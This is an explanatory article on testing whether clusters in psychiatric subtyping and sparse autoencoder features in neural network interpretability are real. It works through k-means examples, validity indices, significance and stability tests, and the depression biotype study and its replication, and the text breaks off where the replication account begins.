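# Testing whether clusters and dictionary features are real: what interpretability can learn from disease subtypes that did not replicate

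## What is claimed when a cluster or a dictionary feature is called real?

Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data without labelled examples. Medical researchers use it to search patients with the same diagnosis for subtypes, which are groups that may have different illnesses. They usually do this by clustering, which sorts cases into groups by similarity. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain how trained neural networks work internally, use unsupervised learning to search for the units in which a network represents its input. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild another network's internal states from a large dictionary of parts.

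Biological subtyping would classify patients by molecular, genetic or imaging measurements instead of symptoms, so that doctors could match a treatment to a patient's group without the usual trial and error (van Haren, 2026, *Does Biological Subtyping of Brain Structure in Schizophrenia Bring Us Personalized Psychiatry?*). In interpretability, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic hope to monitor a network for a particular feature, and to change the network's behaviour predictably by turning features up or down (2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*). Neither plan works unless the groups or features are real in some sense, and researchers use "real" to make several different claims.

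### Six patients and two measurements

One of the simplest clustering methods is k-means. The user chooses the number of groups, k, and the method looks for k centres that lie as close as possible to the cases around them. In the notation of Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, it minimises

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − a(γ(i))‖²

where xᵢ holds the measurements of case i, γ(i) is the one group to which that case belongs, and a(γ(i)) is the centre of that group.

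Six invented patients each have a figure for hours of sleep and an anxiety score out of ten: (4, 8), (5, 9), (5, 7), (8, 3), (9, 2) and (9, 4). With k set to 2 and the first and third patients as starting centres, k-means assigns each patient to the nearer centre. This puts the first two patients in one group and the other four in the other. Each centre then moves to the average of its group, (4.5, 8.5) and (7.75, 4). The third patient is now much nearer the first centre (a squared distance of 2.5 against 16.6) and changes groups. The centres move again, to about (4.7, 8) and (8.7, 3), and the procedure stops because no one else changes groups. The squared distances from each patient to their group's centre add up to 5.3, compared with 66.8 when measured to the average of all six patients. The two groups therefore account for 92% of the variation in the data, which is called the explained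 variance.

Six other patients might instead lie evenly along a line, at (4, 9), (5, 8), (6, 7), (7, 6), (8, 5) and (9, 4). With the two outermost patients as starting centres, k-means cuts the line in the middle and reports two groups of three, which explain 77% of the variance. A clinician could easily find names for them. *Beyond Lumping and Splitting*, a review of ways to divide up psychiatric disorders, calls it a serious problem with this whole family of methods that a clustering algorithm returns the number of groups the user asked for, whatever the distribution of the data. The review also warns that practical algorithms only approximate the best solution, so researchers run them from many random starts. For example, if the first two of the evenly spaced patients serve as the starting centres, the third ends up exactly halfway between the two groups' centres, and the procedure can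 stop at a split of two and four.

### From neurons to dictionary features

A neural network processes its input in layers. For each piece of input (in a language model, a token, which is a word or part of one), a layer computes a vector of numbers called activations, one per neuron. The small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied has a layer of 512 neurons, so that layer computes 512 numbers for each token. Interpreting neurons one at a time, by collecting the texts on which each one fires, often fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. One neuron in that model responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

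The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in very small networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

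Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one feature at full strength also looks like its neighbour at about 31% strength. This interference comes from storing more features than there are dimensions. It stays low if features rarely occur together, and a nonlinear step can suppress what remains, though *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the theory, notes that this also shrinks the true values. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their result carries over to real networks. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), some interpretable features also have a more complicated shape than a single direction.

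If the hypothesis holds, the task is to recover the directions from the activations, and this is the job of an SAE. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers, the sparse code, with one entry for each item in the dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a vector of learned weights and cᵢ a learned offset. The maximum sets every negative value to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of learned directions dᵢ, plus a constant b:

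x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activation vectors (8 billion in the study by Bricken and colleagues):

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity in the code, which pushes most entries to zero. The user sets the penalty's weight, α. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a high α gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction, while a low α gives a denser code and a better reconstruction but makes the features harder to interpret. Some variants replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. The main experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) kept the 64 largest of 16,384 entries for each token and set the rest to zero.

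In an example with three colours and two neurons, let red have the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), all 120 degrees apart, and let the encoder use the same three directions as weights, with no offsets. Green at strength 2 produces the activations (−1, 1.73). The encoder computes −1 for red, 2 for green and −1 for blue, and setting the negative values to zero gives the code (0, 2, 0). The decoder rebuilds the activations exactly from this code. It would also rebuild them exactly from (5, 7, 5), because equal amounts of the three colours cancel out. Both codes therefore have zero reconstruction error, and only the penalty distinguishes them. With α at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the sparse code and 1.7 for the other.

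If red and green are both present at strength 1, the encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0). It identifies the right two colours but at half their strength, and the reconstruction error is 0.25. This error again comes from interference, so the method needs features that seldom occur together.

A dictionary feature, or latent, is one unit of a trained SAE, with its direction dᵢ and firing pattern fᵢ. An underlying feature is a property that the studied network represents, and a dictionary feature may or may not capture one. The literature often blurs the two. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that interpretability papers call features: neurons, directions, dictionary elements and nodes in a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes another ambiguity, that "feature" sometimes means a component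 inside the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

K-means is a special case of the decoder equation in which exactly one entry of the code equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so each patient belongs to one group. In an SAE, several dictionary features fire at once, typically a few dozen for a token. Calling clusters real therefore means claiming that there are boundaries between cases, while calling dictionary features real means claiming that they are ingredients many cases share. Tests designed for one claim need some adaptation before they can be used for the other.

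A dictionary can have millions of entries, too many for people to interpret by hand, so researchers have automated the task. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which a language model is given 40 short passages on which a dictionary feature fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a description of what they have in common. A second model then uses only that description to predict the firing. In a "detection" test, it judges whether the feature fires in each passage. In a "fuzzing" test, it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature fires. With 100 firing and 100 silent passages, guessing gives about 50% accuracy. In an older variant, from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the model predicts the strength of firing at every token,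 and the predictions are correlated with the true values. The result of any of these tests is called an auto-interpretability score.

The scores agree moderately well with human ratings. Paulo and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. They also found that descriptions written from only the strongest examples fitted those examples but missed much of the weaker firing. The score measures how well a description fits a pattern of firing. OpenAI acknowledged that even a high-scoring explanation describes only a correlation and doesn't explain what the neuron does later in the network.

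### Three claims without an answer key

A program that learns to recognise tumours from labelled scans can be tested on labelled scans it has never seen. Clustering can't be tested this way because the true labels are unknown, as Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix (2021) point out in *Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data*. Even where some labels exist, other groupings of the same cases may be equally legitimate. SAEs have the same problem. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether their SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory. Explained variance is a poor substitute. On artificial data with known features, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that three of four SAE designs reached about 71% explained variance while recovering only 7–9% of the features.

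Without a known correct answer to check against, we can support a claim that something is real only with indirect evidence, and the kind of evidence depends on the claim. When researchers proposed four biotypes of depression from brain scans, they were in effect making three claims.

One claim is that the data have the proposed structure and not a simpler one. This is false for the six evenly spaced patients, since a line describes them better than two groups do. It can also be false for real cohorts. *Do Cognitive Subtypes Exist in People at Clinical High Risk for Psychosis?* examined 291 people and found no clear cluster structure in their cognitive test results, although a clustering algorithm would still divide such people into high and low scorers. Van Haren reports that 18 brain-imaging studies of schizophrenia found the same three broad groups, with widespread, regional and slight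 abnormality. But the affected regions varied a good deal between studies, and where the groups differed clinically, they differed mainly in severity, which a single illness of varying degree would also produce. The natural check is to run the same procedure on a null model, meaning data that lack the structure in question. If it gives equally impressive results there, the original results are no evidence for the structure. For an SAE, the null model could be activations from a network that has learned nothing.

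A result is stable if it does not depend on accidents such as the random starting point, the particular patients who enrolled or the size of the dictionary. These accidents include researchers' own choices. Ullmann and colleagues warn that the more clustering methods a team tries, the more likely one of them is to give a pleasing result by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues note that a dictionary feature that looks interpretable may not appear again when training starts from another random seed. But a stable result can still lack structure. If a thousand patients were spread evenly along the line, k-means would split them close to the middle every time.

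The remaining claim concerns something outside the data that produced the result. Patients in different groups might survive for different lengths of time, or respond to different drugs. Bricken and colleagues observe that SAEs are trained only on activations, so a feature's effect on the network's output is independent evidence. When they removed a dictionary feature that fired on Arabic script, the network became worse at predicting Arabic text. Such evidence is valuable, but it does not establish structure either. The psychosis study notes that if everyday functioning declines with cognition, any division into high and low scorers on cognition will yield groups that function differently, whether or not the groups are separate clusters. Conversely, two brain scanners with different calibration could produce clean, repeatable groups of patients that reveal nothing about illness.

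Researchers disagree about whether there is one right clustering or decomposition to find. Hennig argues that there is no agreed definition of a true cluster, and that there should not be one, because people cluster for different purposes. Dividing people into social classes by ownership, occupation, education or wealth gives different results, and each division may be legitimate. Williams and colleagues argue similarly against searching for one true decomposition of a neural network. When a larger dictionary splits a broad feature into several narrow ones, this is a fault only if there is a single correct level of detail, though researchers tend to treat it as one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

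Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite view. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few "atomic" features and that these occur in sufficiently varied combinations. From this they prove that the atomic dictionary is essentially unique, in the sense that any smaller dictionary that still describes every input exactly must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. The theorem does not show that atomic features exist, as they acknowledge, so they derived predictions and tested them on two models that turn text into vectors. One prediction was that many features of a small SAE should survive in all larger ones. About 70% of the features in SAEs with some 4,000 units had a match in every larger size, up to 131,072 units. This is good evidence that features are stable across dictionary sizes, but weaker evidence about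 the network, because a feature could persist if its pattern is common in the text, even if the network doesn't use it.

The dispute affects how much evidence a discovery needs. A hospital that divides a continuum of severity into convenient treatment bands needs stable cut-offs that predict outcomes. It doesn't need a gap between the groups, whereas someone who claims that depression is four diseases has to show one. Similarly, an engineer who uses a dictionary feature to warn of trouble needs it to predict that trouble reliably on new inputs. Claiming that a network represents a concept and acts on it also requires evidence from inside the network.

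## What can validity indices and stability scores show?

Explained variance is little help in choosing the number of groups (k) for k-means, because adding groups raises it whether or not the groups are real. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) describe a common workaround, which they attribute to statistical folklore. Researchers plot the spread within groups against k and look for an "elbow" where the curve flattens. For the six evenly spaced patients, the sum of squared distances within groups falls from 35 with one group to 8 with two, 3 with three and 2 with four. The curve bends at around two or three groups, even though these patients form no real groups.

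### Three indices and the shape of the groups

A validity index scores how compact and separate the groups are, using only the clustered data. The Calinski-Harabasz index, which lay behind the choice of four depression biotypes, is a ratio of the spread between groups to the spread within them:

CH(k) = [B / (k − 1)] / [W / (n − k)]

Here n is the number of cases, W is the sum of squared distances from each case to the centre of its group, and B is the total sum of squares minus W. For the six patients who form two tight groups, dividing them into two gives a W of 5.3 and a B of 61.5, so the index is 46. The best division into three scores 26, and the index correctly peaks at two. For the evenly spaced patients, the index is 13.5 with two groups, 16 with three and 11 with four. A study that chose the number of groups with the highest score would report three subtypes, even though these patients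 are evenly spaced.

The silhouette compares each case with its own group and with the nearest other one:

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

In the silhouette, a(i) is the average distance from case i to the other members of its group, and b(i) is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A silhouette near 1 means that the case sits well inside its group, and a negative one means that it is closer to another group. The average silhouette over all cases is 0.75 for the two tight groups. For the evenly spaced patients, it is 0.51 when they are split into two groups and 0.42 when they are split into three. The two indices therefore favor different numbers of groups for the evenly spaced patients, although these data contain no groups.

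Neither index could have correctly identified the evenly spaced patients as one group. With k = 1, the Calinski-Harabasz formula divides by zero, and the silhouette has no other group to compare with. A researcher who tries every k from 2 to 10 will always find a best score, even when the data contain only one group.

The gap statistic does allow for a single group. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed comparing the spread within groups with what one would expect from reference data without clusters:

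Gap(k) = E\*[log W_k] − log W_k

E\* is an average over simulated data sets, usually with points spread evenly over the range of the real data. The usual rule is to choose the smallest k whose gap is at least the gap at k + 1 minus an allowance for simulation error.

All three measures work best for compact, roughly round groups. The Calinski-Harabasz index and the usual form of the gap statistic use the same sum of squares as k-means, which heavily penalises large distances within a group. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) points out that k-means takes no account of whether gaps separate the groups. A standard test case is a small ball of points with a wide ring around it. Most people see two groups, but the ball and the ring have the same centre, so B is zero and so is the Calinski-Harabasz index. Two points on the ring are on average 1.27 times the ring's radius apart,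 while the ball is one radius away, so every point on the ring has a silhouette of about −0.2.

Hennig argues that the "true" clusters depend on the purpose of the clustering. If so, the indices are not necessarily wrong about the ring, which is a good cluster if separation matters and a bad one if members should resemble each other. He lists 13 properties that people may want from clusters, including small distances within groups, stability and a low number of groups, and shows that some of them conflict. Someone who wants to represent each group of images by a single picture needs members close to a centre, whereas a biologist delimiting species may have to accept very large differences within a species, which makes k-means unsuitable. Hennig therefore wants researchers to say which properties they need before they choose a method. Even when they are looking for structure that exists independently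 of them, he argues, the data alone cannot settle what counts as real. An index that combines several properties into one score already reflects a partial choice of which properties matter.

### A bell curve cut in two

Suppose 200 patients fill in a symptom questionnaire and their scores follow a single Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. There are no subtypes, only people with more or fewer symptoms. K-means with k = 2 splits the patients at about the mean. The average score is √(2/π), or about 0.80, in the upper half and about −0.80 in the lower half. The variance between the two centres is therefore 2/π out of a total of 1, so the split "explains" about 64% of the variance.

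The other scores look good too. The Calinski-Harabasz index is 0.637 / (0.363 / 198), or about 347, and the average silhouette is about 0.55. But the Calinski-Harabasz index grows with the number of cases, so a high value can simply reflect a large study. With 2,000 patients, it would be about 3,500.

The gap statistic does better on the bell curve. Splitting evenly spread reference data in two reduces W, the within-cluster sum of squares, to 25% of its original value, a drop of 1.39 in its natural logarithm. Splitting the bell curve reduces W to 36%, a drop of 1.01. The gap is therefore about 0.37 lower for two groups than for one, so the rule selects one group.

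Real studies measure more than one thing about each patient. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, proved what happens when k-means makes the best possible cut through a Gaussian cloud in any number of dimensions. The share of variance that the cut explains is

(2/π) × λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

where the λs are the variances along the cloud's principal axes and λ₁ is the largest. A round cloud in two dimensions gives 32%. One that is twice as long as it is wide gives 51%, and a very thin one approaches the 64% of the single bell curve. For data of this kind, explained variance depends only on how elongated the cloud is.

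### Testing against data without groups

*Statistical significance of clustering for high-dimension, low–sample size data* (Liu et al., 2008) turned the comparison with a null model into a formal test, SigClust. The test defines a cluster as data from a single Gaussian, so the null hypothesis is that one Gaussian produced all the data.

The test uses the cluster index, which is W divided by the total sum of squares. The researcher splits the real data in two, calculates the index, and estimates the variance of the data along each principal axis. The researcher then draws many artificial data sets of the same size from a Gaussian distribution with those variances, splits each in two with k-means, and calculates its index. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with an index at least as low as the real one. For the 200 questionnaire scores, the real index and the typical artificial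 one would both be about 0.36, so the test would correctly give no evidence of subtypes. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) extends the method to hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree of nested groups and was used for the depression biotypes.

A significant result shows only that the data do not fit one Gaussian. If 200 patients were spread evenly along a line, with no gaps, their index would be about 0.25. The artificial values would average about 0.36, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so SigClust would decisively reject the null hypothesis. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that evenly spread or heavy-tailed data may not count as a single cluster under their definition. They defend this definition because it makes the problem tractable when there are far more measurements than patients. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference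 to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) uses a broader null model, a distribution with a single peak that need not be Gaussian. But according to *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011), no reference distribution is generally applicable to data with several variables, because the geometry of the null affects the result.

SigClust can also miss obvious groups. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) shows that it fails to confirm a division between a few outliers and everyone else. If 2% of patients have scores six standard deviations above the average of the others, they are clearly a separate group. But splitting them off explains only 41% of the variance, less than the 64% explained by a meaningless cut through the middle of a single bell curve. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence against small subtypes.

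The variances are also hard to estimate when a study has, say, 50 patients with 1,000 measurements each. Huang and colleagues found that the original version of SigClust reported clusters far too often when the data varied very strongly along a single direction. Their alternative estimate corrected this but had the same fault in other conditions, so they recommend combining the two.

The null data also have to go through every step that the real data went through. *Systematic Review of Functional MRI Applications for Psychiatric Disease Subtyping* (Miranda, Paul and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 93 people who were healthy or had one of four related psychiatric diagnoses. The researchers first selected the features of brain connectivity that best distinguished these five categories. They then clustered people on those features and recovered the categories almost perfectly. Miranda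 and colleagues call this clustering trivial, since the selection had already built the answer into the data. A test that simulated data only from the selected features would not detect the problem. A fair comparison would shuffle the diagnoses, then repeat the selection and the clustering.

According to the tables in their review, 12 of the 20 studies tested for the absence of groups and 7 did not. The remaining study sorted people into existing groups. Two of the 12 concluded that there was only one group. The tests vary a lot in strength, though, because a study could meet the review's standard just by including k = 1 (a single group) among the options.

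### Measuring agreement between two groupings

Stability is the other common argument for a set of clusters. To say how similar two groupings are, researchers often use the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts pairs of cases:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that both groupings place in the same group. E is the number expected if members were assigned at random and the group sizes stayed the same. M, the highest value S could be expected to reach, is the average of the number of pairs each grouping places in the same group. The ARI is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

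K-means can divide the six evenly spaced patients into groups of three and three, or stop at groups of two and four. The even split puts 6 pairs of patients in the same group and the uneven split puts 7, with 4 pairs common to both. We would expect 2.8 common pairs by chance, and the average of 6 and 7 is 6.5, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32.

Cohen's kappa counts cases instead of pairs:

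κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases with the same label in both groupings and p_e is the share to expect by chance. Five of the six patients keep their label, chance would give half, and kappa is 0.67. The two measures thus give very different numbers for a disagreement about one patient. With two equally large groups and many cases, the ARI is roughly the square of kappa. Kappa also requires that "group 1" means the same thing in both groupings, whereas the ARI ignores the labels.

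Suppose two hospitals each give the questionnaire to 200 patients from the same bell curve, and each finds its own two groups. Their cuts typically fall about 0.13 standard deviations apart. If both hospitals then sort the same people, they disagree on only 5% of them, which gives an ARI of about 0.8 and a kappa of about 0.9. With 2,000 patients each, the disagreement falls to under 2% and the ARI rises to about 0.93. The hospitals agree because they both cut the same bell curve near its middle.

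If the patients instead form a round cloud in two dimensions, every cut through the centre is equally good. One hospital may separate high from low anxiety while the other separates good from poor sleep. Even with the most favourable matching of labels, the hospitals group about a quarter of patients differently on average, and the mean ARI is about a third. Adding more patients does not improve the agreement. Stretching the cloud in one direction makes the results stable again, given a large enough sample, because k-means then cuts across the long axis each time. None of these examples contains any groups, and stability depends on the shape of the cloud.

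### What the theory of stability can prove

von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering Stability*, defines instability as the expected distance between the clusterings that an algorithm finds in two samples from the same source. The distance is the share of points on which they disagree, after one has matched the labels as well as possible. Ben-David, von Luxburg and others proved that, for an idealised k-means that always finds the best solution, instability shrinks to zero as the sample grows whenever there is a single best solution. If several solutions tie for best, usually because the data are symmetrical, instability never disappears. Whether k is the right number does not enter into it. The bell curve has one best cut and the round cloud has infinitely many, which is why they behave so differently.

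von Luxburg calls this result "distressing" for anyone who chooses k by stability, but thinks that it overstates the problem in practice. Real k-means starts from random centres and can get stuck in different solutions. This "jumping" usually changes the groups much more than the slight "jitter" of a boundary between samples, and it can be informative. Suppose that the data come from two well-separated bell curves, and that the algorithm places at least one starting centre in each. With k = 2 it finds the two groups nearly every time. With k = 3 it has to split one of them, and it splits the first about half the time and the second the other half. Instability then reveals that k is too high.

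Stability is much less reliable at revealing that k is too low. One of von Luxburg's examples has three groups, with k set to 2. When the groups are equally large, k-means almost always merges the same two, so the wrong answer is stable. When one group contains 60% of the points, the algorithm sometimes merges one pair and sometimes another. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) gives a similar example in which k-means reliably merges two groups because they are close together.

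Unstable clusters tend to have boundaries that run through crowded regions, where a small shift moves many points. Von Luxburg believes that stable clusters, conversely, tend to have boundaries in sparse regions, but there are counterexamples. How stable a cut looks also depends on what it is compared with. The cut through the bell curve is much less stable than a cut between two distant groups would be at the same sample size, which an ARI of 0.8 doesn't show on its own.

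The encouraging results all assume that well-separated, compact groups exist, so they support using stability to help count such groups but not to show that there are any. They also apply only to small numbers of groups, on the order of 10 rather than 100, so they guarantee nothing for a sparse autoencoder with thousands of dictionary features.

Stability scores also depend on how researchers change the data before clustering it again, for example by taking random subsamples or adding noise. Changing the data too much destroys the structure they are looking for, and changing it too little makes the result trivially stable. One large study of psychosis, which Miranda and colleagues describe, left out one person at a time, which barely changes a dataset of 711 patients. In a study of depression and anxiety symptoms in 1,084 people, the five groups were highly stable over 100 runs, but the reviewers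 could not tell whether the data had changed between runs. Rerunning an algorithm on the same data can show whether it jumps between solutions, but not whether other patients would give the same groups.

Instability also tends to grow with k even in data without clusters. Some researchers therefore divide it by the instability of null data, made for example by shuffling each measurement separately among the patients. Von Luxburg knew of no thorough comparison of these corrections, and in her experience they often made no difference.

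### Why consensus clustering shows clusters so easily

Consensus clustering, which Monti and colleagues introduced in 2003 and the sepsis study SENECA later used, measures how stable clusters are across many random subsamples of the patients. The algorithm clusters each subsample and records the proportion of the time each pair of patients ends up in the same group. These proportions fill a table with one row and one column per patient, as described in R-universe's *M3C* documentation. If the clustering were perfectly stable, every entry would be 0 or 1, and a heatmap of the table with similar patients side by side would show a solid block along the diagonal for each cluster.

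The 200 questionnaire scores would produce a convincing heatmap. If each run uses 80% of the patients, the cut moves very little between runs, and only about 6% of patients are close enough to the cut to fall on their less usual side in more than one run in ten. Nearly nine in ten pairs of patients would therefore have a consensus rate below 0.1 or above 0.9, and the heatmap would show two crisp blocks. In more realistic simulations, artificial patients with no subtypes, but with the correlations between genes found in real brain tumours, can produce blocks as sharp as those from the tumours themselves. Correlated genes stretch the cloud of patients, which makes it easy to cut in the same place every time.

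John, Watson and colleagues (2020) report in *M3C* that Monti's method yields many false positives and is biased towards high numbers of clusters. This is partly because, with ten equal groups, about 90% of pairs are in different clusters in any single run, so most of the consensus table is close to 0 almost wherever the boundaries fall. A later score, the proportion of ambiguous clustering, measures the share of pairs with intermediate consensus rates, but it has the same bias, according to the R-universe documentation. To address these problems, John and colleagues also run the whole procedure on simulated reference data and compare the real consensus table with the simulated ones.

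### Finding the groups again or sorting new patients

Subsamples of one study share its scanners, recruitment and mistakes, so patients from another study provide a stronger test of a subtype. Researchers can do this test in two ways, and papers often call both replication. In a re-derivation, they repeat the whole discovery procedure on the new data and check whether similar groups appear. In a re-assignment, they keep the original groups and assign each new patient to the one that fits best.

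Miranda and colleagues recommend both re-derivation, which tests whether the method generalises, and re-assignment, which tests whether the existing groups predict something of clinical interest in new patients. Their scheme, called "deep validation", also includes following patients over time to see whether their initial groups lead to different courses of illness.

Re-assignment cannot fail in the way that re-derivation can, because a rule that sends every patient to the nearest of four centres will sort any hospital's patients into four groups, or fewer if one stays empty. These groups will also tend to have profiles similar to the original ones. If we apply one hospital's cut through the bell curve to another hospital's patients, the upper group will again have more symptoms, and more of whatever increases with them. This similarity shows that the measurements are related in the same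 way at both hospitals, but it is not evidence that the first hospital found the right groups or that distinct groups exist.

A re-derivation usually needs a re-assignment too, because the ARI compares two groupings of the same people. The researchers cluster the new patients from scratch, assign each of them to the nearest old centre, and compare the two sets of labels. If the original method has no centres, they can train a classifier on the old groups and use its predictions, though von Luxburg warns that nobody knows what bias this introduces. A low ARI could then mean either that the classifier is poor or that the old groups did not reappear in the new patients.

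The psychosis study is an example of re-assignment. It defined three biotypes from cognitive tests and brain responses. A follow-up study then assigned an independent sample of 1,125 people to these biotypes and found reduced connectivity in nine brain networks, some of it specific to particular biotypes. That is evidence that the biotypes are related to brain function, but the follow-up did not test whether clustering the new sample would produce the same three. A schizophrenia study that found two groups by clustering the symptoms of 1,545 patients went further and tested whether the solution held up in a separate sample of 490 from nine hospitals in Asia, Europe and the United States.

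Such tests were rare. Of the 20 studies in the review, 15 examined the robustness of their groups, but most did so by splitting a single data set. Four used external data from several sites, and two sorted new patients into existing groups. Only one followed its patients over time, and it had clustered them by symptoms, which are much cheaper to measure repeatedly than brain activity.

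## What happened to the four biotypes of depression?

Doctors diagnose major depression when a patient has at least five of nine symptoms, so two patients with the same diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. In *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016) used brain scans from 1,188 people to look for more uniform groups of patients, and reported four biotypes. They tested the biotypes on new patients more thoroughly than most of the studies Miranda and colleagues reviewed.

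### Four groups from 33,000 connections

The scans were resting-state functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain while a person lies in the scanner without a task. Two regions count as functionally connected if their signals rise and fall together. Drysdale and colleagues divided the brain into 258 regions and calculated the correlation between every pair, which gave about 33,000 connectivity features for each person. They discovered the groups using data from 220 patients at two sites. All the patients were depressed at the time, and at least two antidepressants had failed to help them.

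Clustering patients on all 33,000 features could produce groups unrelated to depression. Miranda and colleagues mention that variation due to sex, age and brain size might hide the subtypes. Drysdale and colleagues therefore kept only the features that correlated with at least one of 17 symptoms, which clinicians had rated on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression. This left just under 180 features.

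They then applied canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for a weighted sum of connectivity features and a weighted sum of symptoms that correlate with each other as highly as possible:

ρ = max corr(a · x, b · y)

Here x holds a patient's connectivity features, y holds the symptom scores, and CCA chooses the weights a and b. The two weighted sums are called canonical variates, and ρ is their canonical correlation. CCA then finds a second pair of variates that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The squared canonical correlations are the eigenvalues of the matrix

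R = R_yy⁻¹ R_yx R_xx⁻¹ R_xy

where R_xx holds the correlations among the connectivity features, R_yy those among the symptoms, and R_xy and R_yx those between the two sets.

CCA can combine several weaker correlations into a strong one. With a single symptom, it is the same as multiple regression. If two features are uncorrelated with each other and each correlates 0.6 with anxiety, their best weighted sum correlates with anxiety at √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85.

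In the 220 patients, the first two canonical correlations were both above 0.9. One combination of connectivity features correlated with anhedonia (loss of pleasure) and slowed movement, and the other with anxiety and insomnia. These combinations gave each patient two connectivity scores instead of 33,000 features, and hierarchical clustering on the scores produced the four biotypes. Drysdale and colleagues chose four mainly because that number maximised the Calinski-Harabasz index. Each biotype contained between 20% and 34% of the patients.

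Anxiety was higher in biotypes 1 and 4, anhedonia in 3 and 4, and fatigue in 1 and 2. Some differences like these were bound to appear in these 220 patients, because the researchers had selected the features for their correlation with the same symptoms. In a fairer test, Drysdale and colleagues used brain scans to sort 92 new patients into the four biotypes and found similar symptom profiles.

### What the biotypes predicted

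For each biotype, Drysdale and colleagues trained a classifier to tell its patients from healthy people by their scans. Sensitivity and specificity were between 82% and 93%. In a separate set of 125 patients and 352 healthy people, the classifiers were right 86% of the time. This is evidence that the scans of depressed and healthy people differ, but not much evidence about whether the biotypes are separate from each other, since no classifier had to tell one biotype from another.

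Fifty patients had a second scan four to six weeks later, and 90% of them were assigned to the same biotype. This suggests that the connectivity scores are fairly steady within a person, but they could be just as steady if patients varied continuously rather than forming distinct groups.

The most striking result concerned transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment that applies magnetic pulses to the brain through the scalp. Drysdale and colleagues had outcomes for 124 patients who received several weeks of stimulation over the same part of the prefrontal cortex. They counted a patient as improved if their Hamilton score fell by more than 25%.

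| Biotype | Patients | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33 (83%) |
| 2 | 16 | 4 (25%) |
| 3 | 41 | 25 (61%) |
| 4 | 27 | 8 (30%) |

If the biotypes were unrelated to the outcome, differences this large would arise about once in 100,000 studies. The outcomes weren't used to form the biotypes, so this is external validation. However, the 124 patients appear to be the Toronto part of the discovery sample. All of them received stimulation, so we can't tell whether patients in biotype 1 respond specifically to stimulation or would have improved with any treatment.

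Drysdale and colleagues also tried to predict which patients would improve. Guessing that all of them would improve would have been right for 56%. A classifier that used symptoms was right for 63%, one that used connectivity features for 78%, and one that used both connectivity features and biotypes for 90%. The last classifier did about as well on 30 more patients, which is good evidence that scans carry information about who will improve. But because it also used the connectivity features directly, its success in the new patients doesn't show how much the biotypes contributed.

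Drysdale and colleagues regarded the four biotypes as one initial solution, thought further subtypes might be nested within them, and called replication in new data crucial.

### The same procedure in 187 other patients

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, repeated the discovery procedure on 187 Dutch patients and added several tests the original study had left out. Of these patients, 63 had depression, 47 had an anxiety disorder and 77 had both. The team followed the published method as closely as they could and asked the original authors about details their paper did not specify. They did not try to replicate the classifiers or the magnetic stimulation results.

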